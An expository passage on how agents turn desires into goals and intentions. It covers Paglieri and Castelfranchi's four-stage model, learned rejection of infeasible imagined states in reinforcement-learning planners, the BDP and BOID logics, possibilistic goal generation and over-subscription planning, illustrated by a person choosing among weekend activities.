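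They also use "goal" more broadly than this account has so far. For them, every desire is a goal, and an "active goal" is just a desire. Their "chosen goal" is closest to the narrower sense, a desire selected for pursuit. Like Castelfranchi's earlier definition, theirs makes a goal a representation whose function is to guide behaviour. By this definition, Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather is a goal only if something can have a function it will never perform, as a spare tyre that is never needed does.

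### The four stages

| Stage | Beliefs the agent consults | A desire passes if ... | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Motivating beliefs | at least one such belief activates it | It stays inactive |
| Evaluation | Assessment beliefs | she has no such belief about it | It remains a desire |
| Deliberation | Cost, incompatibility and preference beliefs | its cost is acceptable, and it has no conflict or no preferred rival | It remains pursuable |
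| Checking | Precondition and means-end beliefs | she knows a means and believes that nothing necessary is missing | It remains chosen, and waits |

**Activation.** A motivating belief can be *triggering* or *conditional*. A triggering belief activates a goal through an association the agent already has. For example, Noor hears that her club is meeting and immediately wants to run. A conditional belief activates a goal that had a condition attached. If Noor wants to plant her garden once the frosts are over, learning that they are over activates the goal.

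In *Argumentation-based intention formation process* (2019), Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues turned the model into a formal system and illustrated it with robots that search for survivors after a disaster. A robot's goals start out "sleeping", which means they contain a blank, as in taking *x* to hospital. When the robot comes to believe that a particular man is seriously wounded, it fills in the blank and the goal becomes active. A standing desire has no blank to fill, so it is not a sleeping goal. The model therefore has to count Noor's standing desire to plant her garden as active, so "active" cannot mean "occurrent".

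In evaluation, assessment beliefs give an agent reasons not to pursue a goal. The agent may believe that the goal has already come about (a *satisfaction* belief), that it will come about without the agent's help (a *self-realisation* belief), or that it cannot come about (an *impossibility* belief). For example, a robot that can carry at most 80 kg believes that it cannot take a 90 kg man to hospital.

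A desire passes this test unless the agent believes the goal is impossible, so she does not need to believe that it is possible. Like weak realism, the test lets through the Mars rover's desire for a rock that it has not yet assessed. In Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' system, a goal likewise passes the evaluation stage unless there is an acceptable argument against it, while at the other three stages it needs an acceptable argument in its favour.

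**Deliberation.** The agent now considers her pursuable goals together. Cost beliefs are about the resources that each would use up. Incompatibility beliefs come in three types:

- *Terminal* incompatibility: the goals cannot both be true in the same world, such as keeping a tree and having it felled.
- *Instrumental* incompatibility: the agent cannot achieve both at once because they compete for resources, as when a robot has enough energy for only one of two rescues.
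- *Superfluity*: both goals are means to the same end, such as buying the same seedlings at two different shops.

Preference beliefs determine which of the incompatible goals comes first. They include *value* beliefs, about how much a goal is worth given the agent's current interests, and *urgency* beliefs, about when the chance to achieve it will expire.

In the final stage, **checking**, the agent considers whether she can act. Despite their name, precondition beliefs are beliefs that something necessary is missing. It may be missing in the agent herself, such as skill or know-how (an *incompetence* belief), or in outside circumstances (a *lack of conditions* belief). She also needs a means-end belief, which connects the goal to an action or event that would help achieve it.

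Paglieri and Castelfranchi define each type of goal by adding a condition to the one before:

- **Active goal:** GOAL(p).
- **Pursuable goal:** P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(p), and the agent has no assessment belief about p.
- **Chosen goal:** C-GOAL(p) = P-GOAL(p), and she has no cost belief that prevents her from pursuing p, and either she has no incompatibility belief about p or there is no goal r that she prefers to p.
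- **Executive goal:** E-GOAL(p) = C-GOAL(p), and she has no precondition belief about p.

Because the definitions are cumulative, a goal that fails a test keeps the status it already had. An impossible desire is still a desire, and a goal passed over for a competing one can still be pursued if the competing goal is dropped.

The definition of a chosen goal doesn't settle ties between incompatible goals. If Noor valued the lecture and the run equally, neither would have a preferred rival, so both would count as chosen even though she can't do both. The definition needs either a rule for ties or a requirement that chosen goals be compatible. Castelfranchi (2022) gives such a requirement in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, writing that a chosen goal must be coherent with the agent's other intentions.

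### From a chosen goal to an intention

A chosen goal is not yet an intention in this model. Herzig and Lorini blur the difference when they summarise the third stage as "chosen desire (intention)". For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, an intention joins a target, which is what the agent wants to achieve, to a vehicle, which is the action that will achieve it. They give two formulas, where A is an action and Bel means that the agent believes something:

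- **Future-directed intention:** FDI(p) if and only if C-GOAL(p) and C-GOAL(A) and Bel(A is a means to p).
- **Present-directed intention:** PDI(p) if and only if C-GOAL(p) and E-GOAL(A) and Bel(A is a means to p).

In one of Castelfranchi's examples, someone decides in February to spend Easter in Capri. Being there is a chosen goal, and so is travelling there, which she believes is a means to it. She therefore has a future-directed intention, although she is not acting on it yet. At Easter, when she has her ticket and the ferry is running, travelling passes the final check, which applies only to actions, and becomes an executive goal. Her intention is then present-directed.

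Under these formulas, every present-directed intention is also future-directed, because an executive goal is by definition a chosen goal. The label "future-directed" is therefore a little misleading, since it covers any case in which the agent has chosen both an end and a means, whether or not she is ready to act.

The action may be very vague at first. Paglieri and Castelfranchi quote the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom "it shall be the case that p" means roughly "I shall do whatever is necessary to make it the case that p". This helps explain how a person can decide to go to Capri before she has any idea how to get there. But it also weakens the third condition in the formulas, since anyone can believe that doing whatever is necessary for p is a means to p.

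Castelfranchi (2014), in *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, adds that an intention with two layers can fail in two ways. The traveller might miss the ferry and never carry out the action. Or she might catch it but be turned back by a storm, so the action doesn't have the result she wanted. A model that represents an intention only as a desired state would treat these as the same failure.

The model builds intentions out of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treats intention as a basic state in its own right.

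### Noor's desires at evaluation

On Friday, all five of Noor's desires are active, and she evaluates them one at a time.

| Desire | Assessment belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To talk with her dead grandfather | Impossibility | Remains a desire |
| For the day to be dry | Self-realisation | Remains a desire |
| To hear the lecture | None | Pursuable |
| To run with her club | None | Pursuable |
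| To plant her garden | None | Pursuable |

Noor's desire to attend the lecture passes the test even if she doesn't know whether any seats are left. Its conflict with her desire to run does not matter yet, because each is possible on its own. The two are instrumentally incompatible because both would take up her time at three o'clock, and she will have to deal with that in deliberation.

The dry day fails only because Noor is confident that the day will be dry. If the forecast gave an even chance of rain, she would believe neither that a dry day would come about by itself nor that it was impossible. She would then have no assessment belief about it, so the dry day would become pursuable, although she can do nothing about the weather. Castelfranchi (2022) writes that a goal which is neither impossible nor self-realising is "thus up to us", but this does not follow, because an outcome can depend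 on chance or on other people.

The later stages would probably catch the mistake, because Noor has no action that she believes is a means to a dry day. But by then she might have given up something else for the sake of a dry day. Adding an assessment belief that the outcome is outside the agent's control would be simpler. Castelfranchi already provides a basis for this belief. He uses a sunny day as an example of a goal that people cannot pursue, and he distinguishes two kinds of "passive" goal. In the first kind, a person can only wait and hope, while in the second she could prevent the outcome and achieves it by choosing not to interfere, like a parent who lets a child finish a puzzle alone.

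Assessment beliefs can also be false. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, point out that an agent may fail to adopt a desire as a goal because she wrongly believes she has already achieved it or never could. If Noor wrongly thinks the lecture is full, she will not compare it with the run, and her error is hard to discover because she will not try to go. It therefore matters what an agent does with a desire that fails a test. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, designed agents that drop a goal they believe impossible but may readopt it if they later decide they were mistaken.

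In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, by Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, a goal can return to an earlier status if it becomes impossible, or if the agent finds a conflict or a better alternative. The agent cancels a goal if the belief that motivated it no longer holds or if the goal has waited for too many cycles. The agent also keeps the arguments that moved each goal along. If someone later asked why a robot sent a wounded man to a shelter, the record would show whether the robot thought he was too heavy to carry or preferred to rescue somebody else. A model that recorded only desires and intentions could not distinguish these two reasons.

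### Whether the order is fixed

Paglieri and Castelfranchi list several problems with their model, starting with the order of the stages. They suggest that the processes may run in parallel and that the sequence is a reconstruction of the result. In many cases this would make no difference, because the definitions are lists of conditions that a desire can meet in any order.

The order of the tests does matter for one comparison. The definition of a chosen goal excludes p if the agent prefers some incompatible goal r, but it does not require r to be pursuable. Suppose Noor would give up all of Saturday for one more conversation with her grandfather. If she compared her desires before removing the impossible ones, she would reject all the others in favor of the conversation, then remove the conversation as impossible and have no goal left. Evaluation must therefore come before deliberation,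 or at least r must be a goal that has already passed evaluation. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only pursuable goals.

Planning is harder to assign to a single stage. In the model, the agent looks for means at the last stage, after she has chosen her goals. But she often can't tell whether two goals conflict until she knows how she would achieve them. A robot can't work out that it has enough energy for only one rescue until it knows how much each would take. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues therefore make their robots look for plans during deliberation, and a goal without a plan goes no further. The robots use these plans again in the checking stage, to make sure that the circumstances suit at least one of them.

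This works well for a robot with a fixed library of plans, but it is too strict for people, who often choose a goal first and work out how to achieve it later. Castelfranchi (2022) allows for this by requiring only that the agent has a plan or has decided to make one. Requiring a rough plan before the choice and a detailed one afterwards would fit most cases. Noor must have some idea of how she would plant the garden to estimate that it would take four hours, but she need not have decided where to put the beans.

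### Emotions, habits and duties

The model rests on Paglieri and Castelfranchi's postulate of cognitive regulation of action, which holds that an agent cannot activate, maintain, choose or pursue a goal unless relevant beliefs support it. They admit that emotion may be an exception. A man who hears a loud bang may want to get away before he forms any belief about what it was. Cravings seem to be similar, since people often don't notice what triggered them.

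One could save the postulate by saying that the man implicitly believes he is in danger. This is hard to refute, but it explains little if the desire is the only evidence for the belief. Castelfranchi's 2022 paper suggests a better answer for some cases. People sometimes treat a feeling as evidence, so fear leads them to believe there is a threat, and that belief could then activate the goal of escaping. In a panic attack, the fear and the belief strengthen each other. This order of events is plausible when someone has time to wonder why he feels afraid, but much less so in the first half-second after a bang.

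Beliefs may also be unnecessary at the deliberation stage. Paglieri and Castelfranchi ask whether an agent could choose between goals using plain preferences instead of value beliefs. For example, Noor can want to plant her garden more than she wants to run without having any opinion about how valuable either is.

Some purposeful behaviour skips the four stages. Castelfranchi thinks that when an experienced driver brakes at a red light, a learned link between a situation, an action and an expected result produces the movement. The driver expects the car to slow down, but he has not chosen this as a goal. If an ambulance comes up behind him with its siren on, the habit no longer fits and he has to decide what to do. The four stages therefore describe deliberate action, and a fuller model would need a second route for habitual action.

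Duties are hard to fit into the account in the 2006 talk, where active goals are the same thing as desires and every intention therefore begins as a desire. By 2014, Castelfranchi had concluded that an intention need not originate in a desire, because desires are only one kind of goal. His later paper explains that desires come from within the agent and are usually pleasant, whereas duties come from outside, as demands that the agent adopts. Someone who receives a jury summons may intend to attend without finding the idea attractive.

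Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "desire". On a broad definition, a juror who adopts the duty favours attending and so desires it, even if the desire is as cold as the one Lewis found in the voter who backs an unpleasant candidate. Castelfranchi reserves the word for pleasant desires that come from within. But treating desires as only one kind of goal also removes a difficulty in the earlier version. The formulas for intention require the chosen action to be a goal, so if all goals were desires, a person who intended to have a tooth filled would have to desire the drilling. She may want it as a means, but she does not desire it in Castelfranchi's sense. Under the revised version, she can still adopt it as a goal.

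The tests need little change to handle norms and requests. A juror can consider whether attending is possible, whether it conflicts with her holiday and how to get to the court, just as she would if she wanted to go. Shapiro and Brewka's agents work in roughly this way, because they adopt goals at another agent's request. The model would only need to accept norms and requests alongside desires at the activation stage.

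### Learning which states are impossible

An agent can apply the impossibility test only if it has beliefs about what is impossible. In the system of Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues, a programmer writes the rules that produce these beliefs, such as the rule about weight. This is manageable when the programmer also writes the list of goals, but nobody can write a rule for every impossible state that an agent might imagine for itself.

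*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies programs in this position. The programs use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each has a *generator*, a learned model that proposes future states, called *targets*, for the program to consider. A target is closer to a candidate for pursuit than to a desire, because the program has no attitude to it before estimating how much reward would follow.

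Generators sometimes propose states that the program can't reach. If such a state looks valuable, the program may build its plan around it. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a small grid game in which the player must find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster, while avoiding lava. The player can't put down the sword or the shield after picking it up. Infeasible targets in the game are of two types:

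- *Permanently* infeasible targets are not states of the game at all, such as a grid with no player in it.
- *Temporarily* infeasible targets are real states that the player can't reach from where it is now. A player holding the sword can't return to a state in which it has no sword.

A desire that pi be rational resembles the permanent type. Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather resembles the temporary type, because she could once have satisfied it. "Temporarily" is a poor word for this, since in both her case and the game the desire may never become feasible again. The distinction is meant to show that feasibility can depend on the starting state.

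The solution is a separate network, the *evaluator*, which learns how many steps the program would need to reach a target. Let D(s, g) be the number of steps from state s to target g when the program behaves as it currently does. Whenever the program moves from s to a new state s′, the evaluator updates its estimate by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

If s′ satisfies the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If s′ ends the game without satisfying the target, D(s′, g) is infinite.

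Suppose the evaluator starts with an estimate of 5 for two squares, A and B. If the program steps from B onto the target, the estimate for B becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and when the program next moves from A to B, the estimate for A becomes 1 + 1 = 2. If instead the target is unreachable and the program moves back and forth between A and B, the estimate for A becomes 1 + 5 = 6, then B's becomes 7, then A's becomes 8, and so on without limit. The evaluator can therefore learn that a target is unreachable without anyone labelling it, because it only needs to detect whether the program has arrived.

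The evaluator divides the possible number of steps to the target into 16 bins and estimates a probability for each. Adding the probabilities for the first few bins gives the chance that the program will reach the target within the steps they cover. The last bin covers everything beyond the range, so the evaluator can't distinguish a very distant target from an impossible one.

The choice of training examples matters as much as the rule. A common method is to take a state that the program happened to reach and train as though it had been the target. This is an efficient way to learn about reachable states, but it gives the evaluator no experience of unreachable ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore added targets from two other sources, the generator's proposals, including the impossible ones, and states from different attempts at the same task. For example, if the program found the sword first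 in one attempt and the shield first in another, the evaluator can learn that a player with only the sword never becomes a player with only the shield. In the main experiments, half the targets came from the same attempt and a quarter from each of the new sources.

The evaluator was tested in eight sets of experiments with 20 independent runs each. Six sets added it to existing planning programs, and the other two tested its estimates for targets that cover several states. A separate trial used DreamerV2, a more complex program, on Atari video games.

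| Program | How it uses imagined states | Effect of adding the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | Chooses its next subgoal from a network of candidates | It chose infeasible subgoals less often and did better on new tasks |
| LEAP | Builds a chain of subgoals | The same, with a much larger gain in a simpler game without the sword and shield |
| Dyna | Learns from imagined single steps | It performed better on its training tasks |
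| DreamerV2 | Learns from imagined sequences | Negligible gain after 100,000 interactions |

In the sword-and-shield game, only about 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently infeasible and about 5% temporarily so. But if 8% of proposals are infeasible and each plan uses three proposals chosen at random, about 22% of plans will contain at least one infeasible proposal (1 − 0.92³). The true figure may be higher, because a planner looks for the most promising plan rather than choosing at random, and an impossible shortcut can look very promising. LEAP was especially vulnerable, since one bad subgoal ruins its whole chain. It failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that Zhao and colleagues used an 8-by-8 grid for it instead.

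The best mixture of training examples depended on the game. Skipper did best with more of the generator's proposals in the simpler game, where no state is temporarily infeasible, and with more states from other attempts in the sword-and-shield game. A designer who doesn't know which kind of impossibility to expect would have to compromise, as Zhao and colleagues did.

These results are good evidence that a program can learn the test in small games, where the experimenters could calculate the true distances and check the evaluator against them. The Atari trial suggests that the method may not work as well on larger problems. DreamerV2 has no built-in way to tell whether it has reached an imagined state, so Zhao and colleagues built one from how similar the program's representations of two states were and how much reward it predicted for each. They suspect that these representations had not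 stabilized after 100,000 interactions, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs, so it is unclear whether the method would have helped with more training.

The learned test also differs from Paglieri and Castelfranchi's evaluation stage because it estimates what the program would achieve with its present skills. A clumsy player and a player facing a solid wall may both get a low estimate. In the four-stage model, the clumsy player's goal would pass evaluation but fail at checking because of an incompetence belief. This difference affects what the player should do next, since practice might help the clumsy player but won't remove the wall.

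Rejection also requires a cut-off. By definition, a target is feasible if the program has any chance of reaching it in time, but with Dyna, the evaluator rejected an imagined next state if its estimated probability was below 5%. A cut-off makes sense for a program that checks thousands of imagined steps and loses little by skipping one. It would be a bad general rule for choosing goals, because a small chance of something very valuable may be worth pursuing.

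A target can also cover several states, and Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the infeasible ones does not change the probability of reaching the target. The target is therefore infeasible only if every state in it is. The same holds for desires, so whether a desire passes can depend on how the agent describes what she wants. Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather fails, but a desire to hear his voice again would pass if her grandmother had kept a recording.

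*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later presentation of this work, compares the evaluator to a firewall and traces the idea to how people's brains evaluate beliefs. The comparison suits intentions better than desires. A planning program discards a target that fails and generates another or explores at random, whereas Noor still misses her grandfather. Discarding a target does little harm as long as the program's generator can propose the same state again when circumstances change.

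## Choosing among desires that conflict

Once Noor sets aside the desires she believes are impossible or will come true without her, three remain for Saturday: the lecture, the run and the garden. Each is feasible on its own, but the lecture and the run both start at three o'clock, and all three would take seven hours when she has only six. She needs a set of goals that are feasible in combination.

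Many BDI models leave out how desires become goals. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg call desires the "Cinderella of the BDI trinity" because most formal models contain either desires or goals, but not both.

### The BDI interpreter

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff outlined how a BDI agent could run as a program. Their abstract interpreter stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately, keeps a queue of events, and repeats these steps:

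1. Read the queue and generate a list of options.
2. Deliberate, which means selecting some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If there is now an intention to perform a basic action, perform it.
5. Add any new outside events to the queue.
6. Drop satisfied desires and fulfilled intentions.
7. Drop impossible desires and intentions that the agent cannot carry out.

Noor would make her choice in step 2, but the interpreter only names a procedure for this step. For an agent with a complete decision tree, Rao and Georgeff mention two standard rules: maximise the expected payoff, or choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both rules require the agent to already have a payoff for every outcome. Rao and Georgeff also call the interpreter an idealisation. It relies on proofs that no program could be sure of finding, and they don't say how an agent could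 generate options and deliberate fast enough to act in real time.

Step 7 would delete Noor's desire to talk with her dead grandfather the first time round, unless the designer applied it to intentions alone.

In working systems, programmers make much of the choice in advance. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once in trials at Sydney airport. An aircraft can usually arrive on time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave the aircraft agents only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. This works well when the programmers know which trade-offs will arise and how to settle them.

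The first step, generating options, is no easier. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, describe a traveller who has forgotten to pack toothpaste, later passes a drugstore, and decides to buy some. The shop is an opportunity only because the traveller has a standing desire to brush their teeth at bedtime, and brushing requires toothpaste. Wassel and Thomason propose a rule that derives a desire for a resource from the desire for the activity that requires it. A simpler approach triggers a goal when a quantity crosses a threshold, but a robot that recharges only when its battery is below 50% would ignore a charger beside it at 90%, even if it had nothing else to do.

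### Desires as defaults

BDP, a logic of belief, desire and planning, replaces the unspecified deliberation step with rules. It first appeared in 2000, and *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010) sets it out in full. Thomason calls any desire before selection a "wish", even if it is feasible, and calls a desire that survives selection a "want". A want is a goal in the sense used here.

The input consists of fixed facts, a list of actions, and two kinds of default rule, both of the form "if A, then C". A belief rule gives the agent a reason to expect C, while a desire rule gives her a reason to favour C. Either kind applies if she has concluded A and none of her other conclusions contradicts C. However, a desire rule does not apply if the belief rules whose conditions she has met would together rule out C.

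The rules produce one or more *extensions*, which are sets of conclusions that the rules fully support and cannot add to. To test a candidate set, one starts from the fixed facts and applies the rules one at a time, checking that each new conclusion is consistent with the whole candidate set. If this produces exactly the candidate set, that set is an extension.

In one of Thomason's examples, a traveller would like to take a nap but intends to catch a plane. Thomason doesn't write out rules for this case, but they are easy to supply. Suppose at first that the traveller merely desires both, and that the lack of time for both is a fixed fact.

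- Candidate 1 is "plane, no nap". The desire rule for the plane applies, and "no nap" follows from the fixed fact. The desire rule for the nap would contradict the candidate, so it does not apply. The process ends with the candidate, which is therefore an extension.
- Candidate 2 is "nap, no plane". By the same reasoning, this is an extension too.

The logic doesn't choose between them. If catching the plane is instead treated as a fixed fact, because the traveller has already decided to catch it, only "plane, no nap" is left. This gives the right answer, but it represents the traveller as certain to catch the plane rather than just intending to. BDP has no separate category for earlier intentions, which help filter new options.

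BDP then attaches a plan to each extension and checks that the plan would bring about what the agent wants. It keeps the combination only if the fixed facts, the belief rules and the plan's steps are enough to derive everything in the extension without the desire rules.

Given Noor's desires, BDP would return two kinds of extension, one with the garden and the lecture and the other with the garden and the run. Both would include a dry day, because she expects one whatever she does.

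In a similar example from Thomason, a hiker caught in the rain can either walk home to change, which adds two hours of walking, or carry on in wet clothes. Thomason thinks the logic should only make such choices apparent and leave the rest to utility theory, but doubts that utility theory would help this hiker much. Utility theory works best for similar decisions that come up repeatedly, with suitable scales for measuring what is at stake.

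BDP can also return too little. Thomason shows that a robot gets no plan if it wants block A on top of block B but has no information about where B is, because no sequence of moves is certain to work. Noor would be in the same position if she had no idea whether the lecture had any seats left. A belief rule that there are usually seats would let her assume there were some until she learned otherwise.

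A more basic limitation is that conflicts between defaults are winner-takes-all. Wassel and Thomason imagine a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as they want to keep to the diet. This gives two extensions, one with the cheesecake and one with the diet. A low-calorie dessert may be the sensible choice, but it appears in neither extension because the dieter has no desire for it as such. Wassel and Thomason leave this as an open problem.

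### Orders of priority and types of agent

In BDP, beliefs take priority over desires, but nothing ranks one desire above another. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, extended the idea of priority to two more attitudes. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each of the four is a component with its own set of rules. The other inputs are the agent's observations, which no rule can override, and a function that gives every rule a different number. The agent then proceeds as follows:

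1. Start with the observations.
2. Find the rules whose conditions are in the current set and whose conclusions don't contradict it.
3. Apply the rule with the lowest number and add its conclusion to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything new.

The result is a single extension, which goes to a planner. Because the agent returns to step 2 after every addition, an obligation or desire can trigger new beliefs. A desire to go to the dentist, for example, can lead to the belief that the visit will hurt.

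Normally, all the rules of one component come before all the rules of the next, so the order of the components settles any conflict between them. Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, and beliefs come first in six of them. Broersen and colleagues call an agent *realistic* if it has one of these six orders.

| Order | Do earlier intentions override the other motives? | Obligations or desires first? |
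|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Yes (stable) | Obligations (social) |
| BIDO | Yes (stable) | Desires (selfish) |
| BOID | Only desires | Obligations (social) |
| BDIO | Only obligations | Desires (selfish) |
| BODI | No (unstable) | Obligations (social) |
| BDOI | No (unstable) | Desires (selfish) |

The traveller catches the plane under the three orders that put intentions before desires (BIOD, BIDO and BOID) and takes the nap under the other three. In another example, an agent intends to go to a conference, would like a good hotel, and is obliged not to spend too much. Its secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A BIOD agent applies the obligation before the desire and infers that it must take a cheap hotel, while a BIDO agent applies the desire first and takes the good hotel.

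Broersen and colleagues argue that an agent should work out the consequences of each choice before resolving a conflict, although dropping one of the two clashing rules might seem simpler. They use a case from earlier work by Dignum and others, in which Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris but cannot do both. If Al decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task itself is trivial, but failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation. The duty to tell Bob is not one of the two clashing obligations and arises only once Al decides against Bob's task, so Al can take it into account only if he works out the consequences of each choice beforehand.

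Ranking motives by kind can be too crude. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a software agent shopping for a book ends up with three sellers to pay, one copy to buy and a budget of $50.

| Seller | Price | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | A $10 fee, which Amazon may waive |
| An eBay auction | $35 | Damage to its public reputation |
| A book broker | $28 | Some trouble, and a loss of reputation with the broker only |

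The agent's desire to pay as little as possible favours the broker, since $28 plus the $10 Amazon fee is $38. Dignum and colleagues read the penalties as favouring Amazon, while a norm of keeping public commitments favours eBay. Ranking desires, obligations and norms in a fixed order would always produce a choice, but that choice might not be sensible. If Amazon waived its fee or the owner never intended to use eBay again, it would make sense for the agent to change its choice without becoming a different type of agent.

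A ranking also does not record the reason for it. In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) discuss someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way sees a child drowning. BOID gives the right answer if the designer assigns the rescue a higher priority, but its rules don't explain why the rescue has that priority. The revised system adds rules that link actions to their purposes, such as helping the child *in order to* save a life and meeting the friend *in order to* keep a promise, so that the agent can compare the purposes.

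Ordering the four components cannot rank Noor's desires, because all three belong to the same component. She would have to rank the individual desires. If she ranked them by value, with the garden first, then the lecture, then the run, she would accept the garden and the lecture and reject the run because it clashes with the lecture.

BOID also allows an incomplete ranking, in which case the agent calculates several extensions and another component picks one. Broersen and colleagues suggest picking at random, choosing the beliefs first and then the desires, or taking the extension that has most in common with the others. They say all these options have drawbacks and leave the question open.

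### Degrees of desire and possibility

BDP and BOID treat each proposition as desired or not desired, and believed or not believed. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2010), in *Belief-goal relationships in possibilistic goal generation*, study an approach that allows degrees of both, which they also presented that year at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. It uses *possibility theory*, which gives every state of the world a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely unsurprising). These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. A proposition is as possible as the most possible state in which it is true, and the agent believes it to the degree that its opposite is *not* possible:

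belief in A = 1 − possibility of not-A.

If a dry Saturday has possibility 1 for Noor and a wet one has possibility 0.3, she believes to degree 0.7 that it will be dry.

Desires come from rules that can depend on both beliefs and other desires. A rule supports its conclusion only as strongly as its weakest condition. Suppose Noor wants to run if the day will be dry and she wants exercise. If she believes to degree 0.7 that the day will be dry and wants exercise to degree 0.6, this rule supports running to degree min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6. If another rule supports running to degree 0.8, perhaps because a friend will be there, she uses that higher degree. If the forecast worsens and a wet day has possibility 0.9, her belief in a dry day falls to 0.1, and the first rule supports running only to degree 0.1.

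The agent then looks for a set of desires to adopt as goals. The set must be logically consistent, meaning that some state of the world could satisfy all of it, and consistent with the agent's beliefs, meaning that she considers at least one such state possible. Noor's lecture and run are logically consistent but inconsistent with her beliefs, because every state in which she attends both has possibility 0 given the timetable. If she thought the club might conceivably move the run to five o'clock, the pair might have possibility 0.2. The agent prefers the sets that are most possible and, among those, the most desirable. This policy is cautious, since the agent can reject a very desirable set for a much less desirable one that is only slightly more possible.

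Like weak realism, this requirement lets Noor make the lecture a goal without knowing whether there are seats, whereas BDP would require her at least to assume that there are. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi also prove that their agents need not adopt as goals the side effects of their existing goals or anything they believe is inevitable.

The degrees are less useful for comparing sets of desires of different sizes. The framework combines degrees only by taking minimums and maximums, so it cannot directly represent two moderate desires as together outweighing one strong one.

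### More goals than resources

Space agencies often have to choose the best combination of goals that fits within a limit. A Mars rover has more rocks to examine than it has time and power for, and astronomers propose more observations than a telescope can make. Smith argues in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* that existing planners were unsuited to such problems because they took one fixed list of goals and failed unless they could achieve all of it. In *over-subscription planning*, the planner chooses which goals to achieve as well as how to achieve them.

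The planner takes an initial state, a set of actions with costs, a budget, and a measure of how valuable the outcomes are. It searches for a sequence of actions that stays within the budget and ends in the most valuable state it can reach. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) also separates hard goals, which every plan must achieve, from soft goals, which a plan can leave out. Noor's three remaining desires are all soft goals. Her budget is six hours, and six combinations of these desires avoid a clash at three o'clock.

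| Combination | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Run | 1 | 5 |
| Lecture | 2 | 6 |
| Garden | 4 | 7 |
| Run and garden | 5 | 12 |
| **Lecture and garden** | **6** | **13** |

With six hours, Noor should therefore choose the lecture and the garden. If she has only five hours, that combination no longer fits, so her best choice is the run and the garden.

Picking desires in order of value per hour can miss the best combination. The run gives 5 an hour, the lecture 3 and the garden 1.75, so Noor would pick the run, skip the lecture because of the clash, and add the garden, for a total of 12. This is one point below the best total because her sixth hour goes unused. The loss can be much greater. If her only options were the run and a six-hour course worth 29, she would still pick the run first, at 5 an hour against about 4.8. The course would then no longer fit, and she would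 end up with 5 instead of 29.

These sums assume that the values add up. If four hours of digging would leave Noor too tired to follow the lecture, the lecture might be worth only 4 to her. The lecture and the garden would then come to 11, and she should choose the run and the garden. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) defines a version of over-subscription planning that can allow for this. The planner assigns a value to each whole state, so a combination can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. It could also choose a low-calorie dessert if the dieter valued the resulting state highly enough, although no single desire was for that dessert. The paper also defines a best plan with the lowest cost, which would break some ties. If Noor valued the lecture and the run equally, she would choose the run because it takes less time.

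Noor's hours and values are on different scales, and with a budget she never has to convert one into the other. *Net-benefit* planning drops the budget and subtracts a plan's cost from its value, so it requires a common scale. If each hour were worth 1.5 to Noor for other purposes, the lecture and the garden would have a net benefit of 13 − 9 = 4, while the run and the garden would have 12 − 7.5 = 4.5. The garden goes better with the run than with the lecture whenever an hour is worth more than 1, and above 1.75 the garden isn't worth doing.

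Suppose Noor has already planned the lecture and the garden when she learns that she will have only five hours. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies cases in which a planner must cut an existing plan to fit a smaller budget, using only its original actions in their original order. Under that restriction, Noor's best option is to drop the lecture and keep the garden, for a value of 7. If she could choose again from all her desires, she could replace the lecture with the run and get 12. Cutting makes sense when new actions are not allowed or would take too long to arrange, but otherwise it can yield much less value than choosing again.

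### Wishful thinking

A method that reasons from desires can go wrong through wishful thinking, which Boella and colleagues describe as basing beliefs on what it would be desirable to imagine instead of on the evidence.

In BOID, the outcome of a conflict depends on which rules are applied first, and the wrong order can lead to a bad outcome. Broersen and colleagues use Thomason's example of an employee who would like a long vacation but can't get time off work, and who believes that without time off there will be no vacation.

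| Step | Beliefs first | Desires first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There will be no time off | There will be a vacation |
| 2 | There will be no vacation | There will be no time off |
| 3 | The desire for a vacation contradicts step 2, so it has no effect | The belief that there will be no vacation contradicts step 1, so it has no effect |

The employee who puts desires first still believes there will be no time off but expects the vacation anyway, so a desire has overridden a belief. In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) accordingly define a realistic agent as one whose beliefs override its other attitudes. BDP gives belief rules the same priority. A hiker who expects rain, and expects to get wet if it rains, must conclude that they will get wet, however much they would prefer to stay dry.

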